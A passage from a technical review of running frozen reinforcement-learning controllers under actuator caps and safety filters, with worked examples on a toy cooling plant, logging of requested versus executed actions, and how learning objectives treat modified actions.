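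*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a three-month trial in a small office building, in which the team retrained its controller on about one month of winter data. On 11 March the outdoor temperature was much higher than anything in those data. That afternoon the room was above its set point and needed cooling, but the controller shut the cooling off. The team fixed the fault by retraining the controller on all the historical data it had. Warm weather took this controller outside its training data, and a cap that lets a building heat up can do the same.

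### When the bound removes stability

The small plant forgives a great deal, because it loses a tenth of its excess temperature at every step without any help. Whatever constant cooling it gets, it comes to rest somewhere. Other plants move away from their target unless the controller pushes them back. Consider

x' = 1.2x + u

with u between -3 and 3. The strongest available correction turns a positive x into 1.2x - 3, which is smaller than x only if x is below 15. By symmetry, some controller can recover the plant from any x less than 15 in size, and no controller can recover it from further out. With limits of plus or minus 1, the same calculation gives 5.

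From x = 10, full effort within the wider limits reduces x to 9, 7.8 and 6.36 over the next three steps. Within the narrower limits, x rises to 11, 12.2 and 13.64, and reaches about 36 after ten steps. Cutting the limits to a third therefore makes x = 10 unrecoverable.

In general, the recoverable region for a plant with growth factor a > 1 and limits of plus or minus U is

|x| < U / (a - 1)

Disturbances shrink the safe region further. If they can push x by up to 0.4 per step in the wrong direction, the narrower limit of 1 leaves only 0.6 for recovery, and the plant is safe only if it starts with |x| below 3. If they can push by 1 or more, no starting point is safe.

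The loss of recoverable states is easy to overlook. A policy trained with limits of 3 may have returned from x = 8 hundreds of times, so a check against the training data would pass that state as familiar, even though the plant cannot recover from it under limits of 1. A test that starts near zero would also look fine under either pair of limits until a large disturbance arrived.

Control theory makes the same distinction between plants that settle by themselves and plants that don't. *Robust Data-Driven Receding-Horizon Control for LQR with Input Constraints* (2025) proves that its controller for linear plants with limited inputs can find a valid action from any starting state if the plant is stable by itself. For unstable plants, the guarantee covers only a limited region of starting states. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) gives an example with hardware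 limits, a two-wheeled balancing robot. Its linear controller computes a motor voltage, which the software clips to 2.2 volts in either direction. Partly because of this clipping, the controller is certain to bring the robot upright only from states near the upright position.

Rooms and storage tanks usually behave like the cooling plant. A reactor can behave like the balancing robot if its reaction gives off heat and runs faster as it warms, so a lower cap on its coolant is much more suspect.

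### How much performance the bound can cost

Let V(x) and q(x, v) be the policy's state and action values, expressed as future costs on the plant without a bound. The *performance difference lemma*, a standard identity in reinforcement learning, gives the extra cost of the bounded plant exactly:

extra cost = Σ γ^t [ q(x_t, v_t) - V(x_t) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, and x_t and v_t are the states and executed actions of the bounded plant. The result follows because q(x_t, v_t) is the cost of the step plus γV(x_{t+1}), so the V terms in neighbouring steps cancel, leaving the total cost of the bounded path minus V(x_0).

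For the small plant, V(x) is 1.168x². At the set point, one capped step followed by normal control adds a loss of 0.9 × 1.168 × 1², or 1.05, because the temperature rises by 1 degree and the policy then brings it back. The total discounted loss is 316, because the loss term for each step grows from 1.05 to 3.63 and 7.11 as the plant warms, and reaches 88 once the plant is at rest. If the plant stayed near its set point, the total would be only 10.5. Drift therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss, and the lemma includes it only because the lemma uses states from the bounded plant. To apply the lemma, an engineer has to know those states already and also needs their values, which a critic trained between -2 and 2 cannot reliably estimate.

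The *simulation lemma* avoids this requirement by assuming the worst. In the version proved in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026), the return of any policy changes by at most

2γ R_max ε / (1 - γ)²

R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute size. ε measures how much the bound changes the plant. It is the largest difference the bound makes to the probability that the next state falls in any given set, over all states, requests and sets. One factor of 1/(1 - γ) appears because the change can occur at any step, and the other because a plant diverted to a different state may collect different rewards from then on.

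The lemma is useless on the small plant. The plant is deterministic, so the next state is certain to differ wherever the cap acts, and ε is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and temperatures between -10 and 10, R_max is 100 and the bound on the loss is 18,000, though the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1,000.

When all rewards have the same sign, the lemma improves on that obvious limit only if ε is below (1 - γ)/(2γ). This threshold is about 5.6% at a discount factor of 0.9, and would be 0.1% for the Darmstadt heating controller, which has a one-day horizon and a discount factor of 0.998. The same paper also bounds how far the distribution of visited states can shift, at 2γε/(1 - γ), but this bound can also exceed the largest possible value. On the small plant the bound is 18, although the shift cannot exceed 2.

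The lemma can be informative when corrections are tiny compared with the plant's random variation. Suppose the small plant's temperature varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees per step, and no correction exceeded 0.1 units of power. Then ε would be about 4%, and the lemma would limit the loss to 7.2 times R_max, which even in this favourable case is only slightly better than the obvious limit of 10 times R_max. When an operator cap binds for hours, there is no good substitute for simulating the bounded plant.

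### When clipping is as good as possible

No controller could have avoided the frozen policy's loss of 316 on the small plant. When the plant starts at the set point with a load of 3 and a cap of 4, constant cooling at 4 gives the lowest reachable temperature at every step, and these temperatures are all still above the set point. A policy trained under the cap would do the same.

Control engineers have studied this question for *linear-quadratic* control, where the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic. Without limits, the best action is a fixed linear function of the state, u = -Kx. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) describes a region around the set point where this linear law never hits a constraint and remains optimal. Outside that region, the paper uses predictive control.

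For a plant with one input, clipping remains optimal somewhat further out. Suppose the controller executes v now and follows the linear law without limits afterwards. The total cost is then

V(x) + m(v - u)²

where V is now the best cost without limits, u is the linear law's request and m is a positive constant. Limits on later actions can only add to this cost. Among the allowed values of v, the clipped one is closest to u and so makes the expression smallest. If the linear law never meets a limit again after that one clipped step, nothing is added, and clipping has achieved the smallest cost that any controller could.

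With several inputs, m becomes a matrix and the distance is weighted, as in the earlier example of two settings with unequal costs. Clipping each input separately is therefore no longer reliable.

Clipping the linear law can also be optimal for much longer. If the plant has one input and one state variable that doesn't change sign by itself, full effort brings the state towards its target from one side, so a limit on later actions only adds to the reasons for full effort now. This argument fails with two state variables, because the controller may have to start braking early.

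Take a tank whose level is p litres above target, with a net flow of v litres per step. The controller changes the net flow by u:

p' = p + v, v' = v + u

If the penalty is p², the best law without limits is u = -(p + 2v), which brings the tank from p = 10 and v = 0 to its target in two steps. If the valve can change the flow by at most 1 litre per step, the clipped law builds up an outflow of 4 litres per step before reducing it. The level falls to 6 litres below target, rises to 3 above, dips to 1 below and comes to rest after 20 steps, with a total undiscounted penalty of 514. A controller that takes the limit into account when planning can use the changes -1, -1, -1, 1, 1, 0 and 1 to reach the target in 7 steps without overshooting, with a total penalty of 351.

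*Indirect Adaptive Optimal Control in the Presence of Input Saturation* (2023) proves that the best constrained action is the allowed action closest to an unconstrained optimum, in a distance weighted by the cost of control. That unconstrained optimum depends on the marginal value of the state in the constrained problem, which takes later limits into account. The ordinary linear law and a policy trained without the limits both lack this information, so the theorem doesn't justify clipping them, regardless of the number of inputs.

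### Experiments that changed the actuator and kept the policy

Most direct tests of frozen policies with altered actuators come from robotics. The largest, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compared 20 learning algorithms on simulated tasks, six of them standard and fourteen with some provision for changed conditions. After training, the researchers froze the policies and tested them under 220 altered conditions, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition. They multiplied the actuators' strength by factors from 0.6 to 1.4 for walking robots, and by as little as 0.05 in one maze task. Other conditions changed gravity, friction or body shape, or turned the executed action away from the requested one.

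Average scores across all these changes fell as the changes became more severe. The fourteen robust algorithms led the standard ones by 10.3 points on a normalised scale under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. An algorithm's stated purpose poorly predicted its strengths. Among the algorithms that learned by interacting with the simulator, the one that performed best under altered actions had trained against falsified sensor readings.

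In a simulated drawer-opening task, two methods both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, but one kept its joint movements within the permitted budget in 84% of episodes and the other in none. A frozen policy can therefore keep doing its task under changed conditions while breaking a limit that the performance score doesn't measure.

*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) tested policies on robots with weakened joints. With five degraded joints, a four-legged robot lost stability under the baseline policy, while a policy that received each joint's condition as an input kept walking and shifted effort to the healthy joints. On a cabinet-opening task, the baseline scored 60.1 and the policy with the joint-condition input scored 68.2. Training with weakened joints but without that input helped less. This suggests that a policy meant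 to run under varying caps should receive the current cap as an input, although the input is useful only if the policy was trained with it.

Heat, high current and low voltage also weaken actuators. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) tested 18 combinations of robot-arm policies and tasks under these stresses, with and without a separately trained component that adjusts the policy's actions. The adjustment raised average task success under stress by 44.8 percentage points in one combination and by 7 in another. Adjusting the actions could therefore avoid at least that much of the loss on the same weakened hardware, and the avoidable amount differed greatly between policies.

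A weakened actuator is a gentler test than a cap in one important respect, because it still delivers part of any increase in the request. Suppose the small plant receives only 60% of every request. At the set point it gets 3.6 units, even less than the cap of 4 allows. But as the temperature rises, the policy requests more and the plant receives more. It settles at x = 3, where a request for 9 delivers 5.4. Under the cap, x goes to 10 because additional requests have no effect. Good results with weakened actuators therefore don't show that a policy will work under a cap.

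The same reservation applies to an encouraging result from building control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tested a trained controller in simulated buildings with poorer insulation than the one it was trained on. Average comfort violations stayed near 0.1 °C in most buildings and reached about 0.5 °C in the worst. Poorer insulation increases the demand for heat, as a heavier load increases the demand on the small plant, but the test did not narrow the controller's range of action. The controller could presumably respond by heating more, which a cap would prevent.

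Corrections don't always make a frozen policy worse. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) simulated a polymerisation reactor and trained policies on records of conventional controllers with random tunings. At run time, a second network rated each action, and the software moved the action slightly towards a better rating. A policy that only imitated the records was sluggish, and the corrections raised its score fourteenfold but caused some early overshoot. They hardly changed a stronger policy. These corrections were designed to improve control, unlike those of a cap or a safety layer. The drone policy of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues lost about a tenth of its return, from 222.1 to 200.2, when they applied a safety filter only at evaluation.

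None of these experiments put a fixed cap on a trained cooling controller. A simulation of the specific plant is better evidence for that case than any of the numbers above.

### A check before the cap takes effect

An engineer can start with a calculation that doesn't involve the policy. At rest, the cooling has to remove all the incoming heat. On the small plant, a load of d degrees per step needs 2d units of cooling to hold the set point, so a cap of 4 can hold it up to a load of 2. Above that the plant comes to rest at

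x = 10(d - 2)

This reaches the edge of the training range at a load of 2.2. If the weather records or production plans contain long periods above 2.2, we can tell without a simulation that the plant will leave the range on which the frozen policy was trained. Short peaks matter less. For example, two steps at a load of 3 take the plant from its set point to 1.9, which is still inside the range.

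For an unstable plant, the engineer also needs the recoverable region under the new limits, and should compare it with the largest disturbance on record.

The next step is to simulate the complete loop with the actual policy network and clipping or projection code, under realistic loads. The simulation should cover the whole time the cap will be in place, since the small plant looks normal for the first two steps. The starting states should include the worst ones in the logs.

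The plant model must respond correctly to actions, and a low prediction error doesn't ensure this. In the office-building trial, a standard neural network predicted room temperature with an average error of 0.38 °C, slightly better than the 0.41 °C of a network with built-in physical rules. But when the researchers varied the heating and cooling power between 4 and -4 kilowatts, the standard network's predicted temperature did not change, so it would predict that a cap on power is harmless. Durkin and colleagues found a similar problem with their cost estimates, where the more accurate of two networks gave worse corrections, often changing the coolant temperature in the opposite direction. A simple test is to give the model a lower cooling power and check whether the predicted room temperature rises by a plausible amount.

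The next step is to compare the simulated states with the training data. Checking each variable's range separately is a start, but the data may include many warm rooms and many nights without including a warm room at night. A better check measures the distance from each simulated state to the nearest training records and compares it with the usual distances among those records. In the small plant's simulation, only the first three states lie inside the training range.

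When the simulation leaves the range of the training data, the policy's output is a guess, so the engineer should try different outputs. One way is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting values and check whether their outputs still agree. A harsher test is to assume the least helpful output, which here is no cooling. The small plant would then end up 30 degrees above its set point, and the operator can judge whether the equipment would withstand that.

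Safety margins from the old logs also need checking after a cap is added, because the cap changes the trajectories even though the policy stays the same. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses recorded runs to set an error threshold that new runs will stay within with a chosen probability. The paper notes that the threshold holds only for the policy that produced the runs, since a different policy leads to different trajectories, and it adds an allowance for the difference. A margin measured before the cap needs a similar allowance or fresh data.

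If the small plant fails this check at a load of 3, the operator can raise the cap to 5.6, reduce the load to 2.2, or apply the cap for at most two steps at a time. If none of these is possible, a trusted controller should take over before the temperature reaches 2. That controller will not keep the plant cooler than the cap permits, but its behaviour at 10 degrees above the set point will be known in advance.

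## Recording actions and checking value estimates

Once a cap is in force, the plant's logs accumulate many steps at which the requested and executed actions differ. These differences do not change a frozen policy, but engineers use the logs to fit plant models, check value estimates and eventually retrain the policy. What they can learn depends on whether the logs record the requested or the executed action.

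### What to log

Suppose the small plant runs for a month without a cap and another month with the cap of 4, and the log stores the temperature, the request and the next temperature. At x = 2 the policy requests 8, and the next temperature is 0.8 in the first month and 2.8 in the second. The log therefore shows two outcomes for what looks like the same action in the same state. A learner that minimises its squared error will predict the average, which is 1.8 if the two months contribute equally. The plant never goes from 2 to 1.8 after a request for 8, and collecting more data of the same kind won't remove the error.

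The mixture also distorts the apparent strength of the cooling. Each extra unit requested lowered the next temperature by 0.5 degrees in the first month and had no effect in the second. If the requests varied a little around the policy's output, a model fitted to both months will put the effect at about 0.25 degrees. An engineer who uses that model to size a new cap will choose a value that is far off.

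A plant historian, the database in which an industrial site keeps its measurements and settings, may have the opposite gap. If it stores only valve positions, it records the executed actions but not the requested ones. At x = 2, a setting of 8 leads to 0.8 and a setting of 4 leads to 2.8, so the data from the two months are now consistent, and a plant model fitted to them can be correct. But the record is misleading about the policy. As the capped plant warms, the recorded setting stays at 4, so the controller appears not to respond to temperature, although its requests keep rising. A new policy trained to imitate this record would supply 4 units at any temperature, and the plant would drift to 10 degrees even after the operator had lifted the cap.

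When a cap holds a setting at its limit for weeks, the log also shows no variation in that setting. Luo and colleagues had the same problem with the data from their old controller.

A usable log needs at least four entries for each step:

- The requested action, taken before any limit applies. If the policy draws its actions at random, the log should also hold the probability density of the draw, which some learning algorithms need later.
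- The executed action, measured as close to the equipment as possible. A safety layer's output isn't always what the plant receives, because a building's management system may still change it.
- The active bound, with its value and its origin. For a safety layer this means the version of the software and the limits that were binding.
- The time of any change to the bound. A step during which the bound changed belongs to neither period, and it is safest to leave it out of training.

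The third entry fixes the mixed log. With the cap as an additional input, a request for 8 at x = 2 has one outcome when there is no cap and another when the cap is 4, so the learner can distinguish them instead of averaging them. In decision-process terms, the cap was a missing part of the state. It is hard to reconstruct afterwards, especially where operators have changed limits many times in small steps.

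### Four ways to store a transition

Learning algorithms work from *transitions*, records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a bound changes the action, someone has to decide which action goes into the record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways. For the step from x = 2 under the cap, with a penalty of 0.1 times the squared correction, they look like this:

| What is stored | Action | Reward | Next state |
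|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 8 | -4 | 2.8 |
| Request with penalty | 8 | -5.6 | 2.8 |
| Executed action | 4 | -4 | 2.8 |
| Both | 8 and 4, as two records | -5.6 and -4 | 2.8 |

The next state is always the one the plant reached. The paper lists which action 16 earlier general-purpose methods stored. Eight stored the requested action without a penalty, six stored it with a penalty, and two stored the executed action.

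On-policy algorithms should get the request. According to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues they must, because these algorithms assume that the current policy generated the recorded actions. To see how much harm the executed action can do, suppose the policy at x = 2 draws its request from a normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 1. The standard policy-gradient update moves the mean by an amount proportional to

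(result compared with expectation) × (stored action - mean)

All but about 3 in 100,000 draws exceed 4, so under the cap the executed action is almost always 4 and the second factor is almost always -4. A critic from before the cap estimates the cost from x = 2 at 4.67. The step costs 4 and leads to 2.8 degrees instead of the expected 0.8, so the result is 7.6 worse than expected. The product is about +30, and the update raises the mean request above 8. This moves the policy away from 4 as if it had made a poor choice, when the cap had imposed that action.

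When the requests are stored, the second factor is positive for draws above 8 and negative for draws below it. The plant's response is the same for nearly all of them, so the effect of the unexpected cost of 7.6 cancels out over many draws. The policy learns nothing from these steps, but they don't push it in the wrong direction.

Clipping also changes the distribution of actions, which makes it awkward to use the executed action to compute the policy's probability. A normal distribution gives no single value a positive probability, but the clipped one puts nearly all its probability on exactly 4. Markgraf and colleagues note that the distribution after projection has no closed formula in general. Following earlier work, they use the executed action to evaluate the result and the requested action to compute the policy's probability. This requires logging both actions.

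Off-policy algorithms can store the requested action, or they can store the executed action and treat the safety layer as an expert to learn from. To update the critic, the algorithm also needs an action for the next state, which it normally takes from the policy. If the critic evaluates executed actions, the algorithm must apply the bound to that next action before using it.

Two recent methods that follow this rule build on soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward. The critics in *SAFTER* (2026) learn from the executed action and use a filtered next action. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same and stores both the requested and executed actions with each past transition. It computes the bonus from the probability of the next requested action, because that is the action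 the policy sampled.

### What the benchmark found

The most systematic comparison of the four ways is still the one by Krasowski and colleagues, although it is several years old. On the simulated drone, storing the requested action with a constant penalty for each intervention gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions, both when the safety layer replaced disallowed actions and when it projected them. The average reward was even higher than that of learners trained without a bound.

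The other results depended on the safety layer. With projection, storing the plain request gave poor results, and storing the executed action or both actions helped. With random replacement, storing the executed action made training worse. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a replacement usually lies further from the request than a projected action does, so the policy is less likely to have produced it. The harm was clearest with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, which fits the calculation above. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and storing the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

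Later work has mostly refined the advice about the penalty. Markgraf and colleagues report that penalties proportional to the size of the correction often did better in earlier studies than constant penalties or none. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained PPO on a simulated drone with a penalty on the squared correction. With the safety filter on, the average return was 212.6, 214.1, 210.7 and 202.4 for penalty weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The spread within each setting was about 14, so the results for the first three weights are hard to tell apart, and only the largest weight seems to have lowered the return. It is reassuring that weights across a hundredfold range worked, but this was one task with one algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may need careful tuning elsewhere, or may fail because the learner finds an unintended way to avoid it.

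Penalising corrections also changes the critic's value estimates. When the capped small plant is at rest at 10 degrees, the policy requests 16 and the correction is 12. If the penalty equals the squared correction, each step has a reward of −100 for the temperature and a penalty of 144. A critic trained on the total will estimate a value of −2,440, of which only −1,000 comes from the temperature. Markgraf and colleagues show that the penalised value always splits into two such parts, and one of their methods trains a separate critic for the penalty. Storing the reward and the penalty in separate columns makes this method possible and lets operators see the plant's true performance.

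### An old critic on a capped plant

A critic trained before the cap was imposed goes on producing plausible numbers, because nothing in its inputs has changed. For the small plant, those numbers follow 1.168x². The true discounted cost under the cap, for the frozen policy and any x of at least -2, is

3.69x² + 31.5x + 316

This follows from adding up the discounted squares of the capped temperatures. The two formulas give very different values:

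| x | Old critic | True cost under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | 4.67 | 268 |
| 0 | 0 | 316 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 394 |
| 10 | 117 | 1,000 |

The old critic ranks the states in the wrong order and also gets their values wrong. It assigns equally low values to being 2 degrees too cold and 2 degrees too warm, and the highest value to the set point. Under the cap, being too cold is better than being at the set point, because the plant is about to warm up and the stored cold delays this. A policy improved using the old critic will therefore steer toward the wrong temperatures.

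Evaluating the critic at the executed action instead of the requested one helps a little. At x = 2, the old critic's estimate is 4.67 for the requested 8 units and 12.2 for the executed 4. The second estimate accounts for the next temperature being 2.8, but it still assumes that the policy will have full cooling power from then on, so it falls far short of 394.

Retraining on capped data can close the gap if the update uses the filtered next action. At 2.8 degrees, the policy requests 8.8 units and the plant receives 4. If the update uses 4, each estimate depends on another that the capped data keep correcting, and the estimate for 4 units at x = 2 gradually rises to 394. If the update uses 8.8 and the critic stores a separate value for each action, the estimate at x = 2 stays at 12.2 however long training lasts, because no capped record has an executed action of 8.8 that could correct the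 old value. A neural network's estimates for different actions affect one another, but it would have no better evidence about 8.8.

Even correct retraining takes time. At 10 degrees, each full update replaces the estimate V with 100 + 0.9V, which removes a tenth of the remaining error. Starting from 117, it takes 44 full updates to reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size. Learning algorithms usually make only part of a full update at each step, so they need more steps. Until the estimate has recovered, the policy should not rely on the critic's estimates.

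An engineer can test an old critic on the first few hours of capped data. On the uncapped plant, the critic's temporal-difference error was zero at every step. On the capped plant, the error equals the loss per step from the performance difference lemma, which rises to 88 once the plant is at rest. Dividing the unrounded loss by 1 - 0.9 gives 883, the amount by which the old estimate at 10 degrees is too low. On a real plant the errors fluctuate, so an engineer would compare their average before and after the change. A lasting shift of the average away from zero means the critic no longer describes the current plant and policy.

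### Estimates for actions that never reach the plant

The small plant's old critic is wrong because the plant has changed. A different error can arise even when all the data come from the capped plant. Q-learning updates its estimates towards

step cost + 0.9 × (lowest estimate over all actions in the next state)

If the log contains executed actions, the data never include an action above 4. The algorithm still searches from 0 to 20 for the lowest estimate, and may find it at an action for which it has no data.

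Let the capped plant rest at 10 degrees, so that the next state is always 10 and the executed action is always 4. The estimate for 4 units then depends on what the critic happened to contain, before training, for the actions it cannot try:

| Lowest starting estimate for untried actions | Estimate for 4 units after training | Action the learner prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | an untried one |
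| 104 (the old critic's figure for full cooling) | 194 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 4 |

Only the last row is right, and only because the starting values were pessimistic. In the first two, the value estimate includes relief at the next step from an action that the plant will not receive. When the learner then requests 20, the plant receives 4 and the log records 4, so nothing in the data contradicts the estimate for 20.

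The temporal-difference test doesn't detect this error. In the second row, 194 equals 100 + 0.9 × 104, so the critic's estimates are consistent with each other and the average temporal-difference error is zero. To find the fault, an engineer has to add up the discounted costs that followed and compare the total with the estimate. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 steps cover 99% of the weight. With the factor of 0.998 that a one-day horizon would need in the Darmstadt heating network, the same comparison takes about 2,300 steps, or nearly five days, and the bound and the policy have to stay fixed throughout.

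Q-learning can be corrected by searching only the allowed actions in the next state. Gros and colleagues require this at every update, and they also require the algorithm to search only the allowed set when it chooses an action. Krasowski and colleagues build the same restriction into Q-learning with masked actions. In the example, limiting the search to 4 units or less gives 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,000, and the estimate settles at that value from any starting point. *Sarsa*, a relative of Q-learning, uses the action recorded at the next step instead of searching for the best one. Gros and colleagues point out that it needs no special care. Under a bound, the recorded action is always an allowed one.

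Markgraf and colleagues make the same point about actor-critic methods, noting that a critic that learns only from executed actions has no meaningful values outside the safe action set. This is harmless unless the critic is used to rate actions outside that set, as it is in some safety layers. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) examines a safety layer based on a critic that estimates how safe an action is. The training data come from a cautious policy, which in the paper's example may never grasp the bag that the task involves. At run time, the critic has to rate requested actions such as dragging the bag along the table, which are probably missing from its training data, so the safety layer can be least reliable for the actions it is meant to check.

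### Objectives that count the bound and objectives that ignore it

The examples so far suggest that the same bound can affect two algorithms quite differently. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out why. They add one element to the ordinary decision process, a function

P_A(v | π, x)

which gives the probability that the plant receives action v in state x when the learner's policy is π. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. For the small plant's cap, P_A leaves requests of 4 or less alone and moves all the probability above 4 onto 4 itself. The function can also describe worn actuators, or an inspector who approves or refuses an action after examining the whole policy.

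In an ordinary decision process, several definitions of the best policy agree. Once P_A changes the actions, they no longer do. Langlois and Everitt compare four:

- *Reward maximisation* looks for the policy with the highest total reward in the process as it really runs, including the modification. Evolution strategies, which try out random changes to a policy's parameters and favour those that score well, work this way.
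- *Bellman optimality* requires the value of an action to equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning aims at this.
- *Virtual policy values* replace the best next action with the one that the policy would request.
- *Empirical policy values* use the next action that the plant would actually receive.

For the last three, the policy then chooses the action with the highest value.

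P_A does not appear in the equations for Bellman optimality or virtual policy values. Solving them therefore gives the best policy for a plant without modification, even if all the data come from a modified plant. The reward maximisation objective fully includes the effect of the modification. Empirical policy values include its effect at all later steps, but not on the action being chosen now.

For the small plant at x = -2, the best action without a cap is 2.4 units, which brings the plant to its set point in one step. With the cap, it is best to keep the plant cold for as long as possible.

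| Objective | Request at x = -2 | Executed | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 4 or more | 4 | 268 |
| Bellman optimality | 2.4 | 2.4 | 289 |
| Virtual policy values | 2.4 | 2.4 | 289 |
| Empirical policy values | 10.9 | 4 | 268 |

The first and last rows lead to the same plant behaviour for different reasons. A policy based on empirical values accounts for the coming shortage of cooling by requesting 10.9 units, enough to cool the plant at once to about 4.3 degrees below the set point. It makes this request as if the cap did not apply to the present action. Clipping makes that mistake harmless here, but it would do damage if a safety layer shut the cooling off in response to excessive requests. Only reward maximisation would then reliably learn to request less.

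Objectives that count the bound's later effects can also favour states in which the bound binds less.

Another weakness of empirical policy values is that a policy satisfying them may not exist. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which the modification applies only when the policy is certain to choose one particular action. In that example, no policy is the best response to its own values. They prove that the corresponding form of Sarsa converges whenever a solution exists. Apart from the bonus for randomness, the critics in *SAFTER* use the same kind of target, with a filtered next action. *SAFTER* avoids the mistake about the present action differently, by also passing the policy update through the filter.

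To predict how an algorithm will treat a bound, an engineer has to check which next action enters its update. Leike and others had found in an earlier experiment that Q-learning ignores modifications while Sarsa accounts for them, and suspected that this was because Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt's theory contradicts that explanation, because a version of Sarsa that uses virtual policy values is on-policy but ignores the modification as Q-learning does.

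### Why a hard cap falls outside the theorem

Q-learning trained under a cap is not guaranteed to learn a policy for the uncapped plant. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values of the unmodified process, but only if the plant executes every action in every state infinitely often. A cap of 4 that is always in force prevents this, because the plant never executes an action above 4, even when random exploration requests one. Langlois and Everitt note that the usual ways of adding random actions no longer guarantee enough variety.

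The theorem therefore does not cover Q-learning under a permanent cap, where the outcome depends on the starting estimates, as in the table for the plant at 10 degrees. The theorem may apply when the modification is intermittent. If the operator caps the plant on some days and the learner keeps exploring on the others, the log can contain all actions in all the relevant states. Q-learning on executed actions then learns action values for the uncapped plant. These are useful if the cap will soon be removed permanently, but on capped days the policy will still act as if it had full cooling.

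When the log stores requests, the algorithm treats each request as the action. The log shows requests for 4, 8 and 20 at x = 2 all followed by 2.8 degrees, and the learner treats this as how the plant responds to those requests. The learner can also try every request, including those that the cap reduces, so the theorem's condition can again be met. Q-learning then converges to the best policy for the capped plant. At 10 degrees it assigns a cost of 1,000 to every request of 4 or more, and at x = -2 it learns to request at least 4. Krasowski and colleagues summarise the paper by Gros and colleagues as finding that Q-learning needs no adjustment when the log stores requests, which is correct. In the paper itself, Gros and colleagues call for a search restricted to allowed actions, which is needed when the log stores executed actions.

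Langlois and Everitt illustrate the choice with a small grid task. The learner can pick up a bottle of whisky on its way to a goal, which gives a small reward but makes most of its later moves random. In their tests, Q-learning trained on executed moves took the whisky, because its equations leave out any later interference with its actions. An evolution strategy and the version of Sarsa with empirical values avoided it. If the log had stored the intended moves, the randomness would have been treated as part of the grid, and Q-learning would also have learned to avoid the whisky. In a cooling plant, the equivalent could be running a pump in a way that saves energy today but wears out its valve.

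This approach works only if the modification depends only on the current state and request. Clipping and projection meet this condition if the state includes the active bound. For timing rules, the state must also include the time since the last switch. Modifications by an inspector who judges the policy as a whole do not meet the condition. Where the cap binds, request-based critics also assign the same value to all requests that have the same effect on the plant.

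Data for critics that learn from requested actions also go out of date when the bound changes. Suppose an engineer wants to reuse the small plant's uncapped records to train such a critic for a cap of 4. A record is still valid only if the new cap would not have changed its executed action. The frozen policy requested between 4 and 8 units, so only the request for 4 at x = -2 is still valid. A critic that learns from executed actions can use all of the old records, because 8 units of cooling at x = 2 lead to 0.8 degrees regardless of later changes to the cap. Each update only has to apply the current cap to the next action. For an off-policy algorithm on a plant whose limits change every few weeks, this is a strong reason to train the critic on executed actions.

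## Deciding whether to train with the bound in place

An existing policy can run under a bound unchanged or be retrained with the bound in place. A new policy can be trained under the bound from the start. Keeping an existing policy unchanged requires no new data, but the plant may run worse than it has to. Retraining takes data, time and another round of testing, and the new policy may do worse than the old one if the bound is later removed.

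### When retraining has nothing to gain

With a cap of 4 and a load of 3, every request of 4 or more has the same effect, and full cooling is the best response. The small plant's frozen policy already produces full cooling, so retraining would leave the discounted cost from the set point at 316.

This is true of the formula 6 + x. A network whose output bends downwards outside its training range would gain from retraining, because it would then get data at 10 degrees. But a simple rule that requests full cooling above 2 degrees would fix the same fault with much less work.

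A policy can improve only if it still has a choice that affects the plant. A second actuator can provide one. In the two-pump example, resetting the uncapped pump cut the cost from 4 to 0.36. Timing can also provide one. Suppose the small plant's load is usually 1 degree per step but rises to 3 for two steps, and the policy requests 2d + x, where d is the present load. Under the cap, the temperature rises from 0 to 1 and then 1.9 before it falls back, and the squared errors add up to 5.3. Applying all 4 units one step before the peak would instead take the temperature to -1, 0.1 and 1.09 before it returned to the set point, for a total of 2.4. Training with 20 units available did not reward acting early, and the policy can learn to do so under the cap only if its inputs include a forecast or the time of day.

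Before retraining, an engineer can estimate the possible gain by simulating the frozen policy under the bound and comparing it with a planner that takes the bound into account. For the tank with the slow valve, the frozen policy had a penalty of 514 and the planner had 351, so retraining might reduce the penalty by about a third.

Some bounds hardly disturb a frozen policy. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested robot policies learned from demonstrations, using a filter that slows the robot near people but keeps it on its planned path. On real robots, the policies succeeded in about 80% of trials with or without the filter, and their success rate with it was 37% higher than with a barrier-function filter. Because the path stays the same, the robot mostly passes through positions its policy was trained on. A cap on cooling power can't be made as gentle, because less cooling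 changes the temperatures.

### The perfect-filter theorem

Oh and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for training under a bound. They consider a plant with failure states that it must never enter, and define the safe set as the largest invariant set that contains no failure states. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in this set.

A *perfect filter* meets two conditions:

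1. Whatever the policy requests, the executed action is safe.
2. If the request is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

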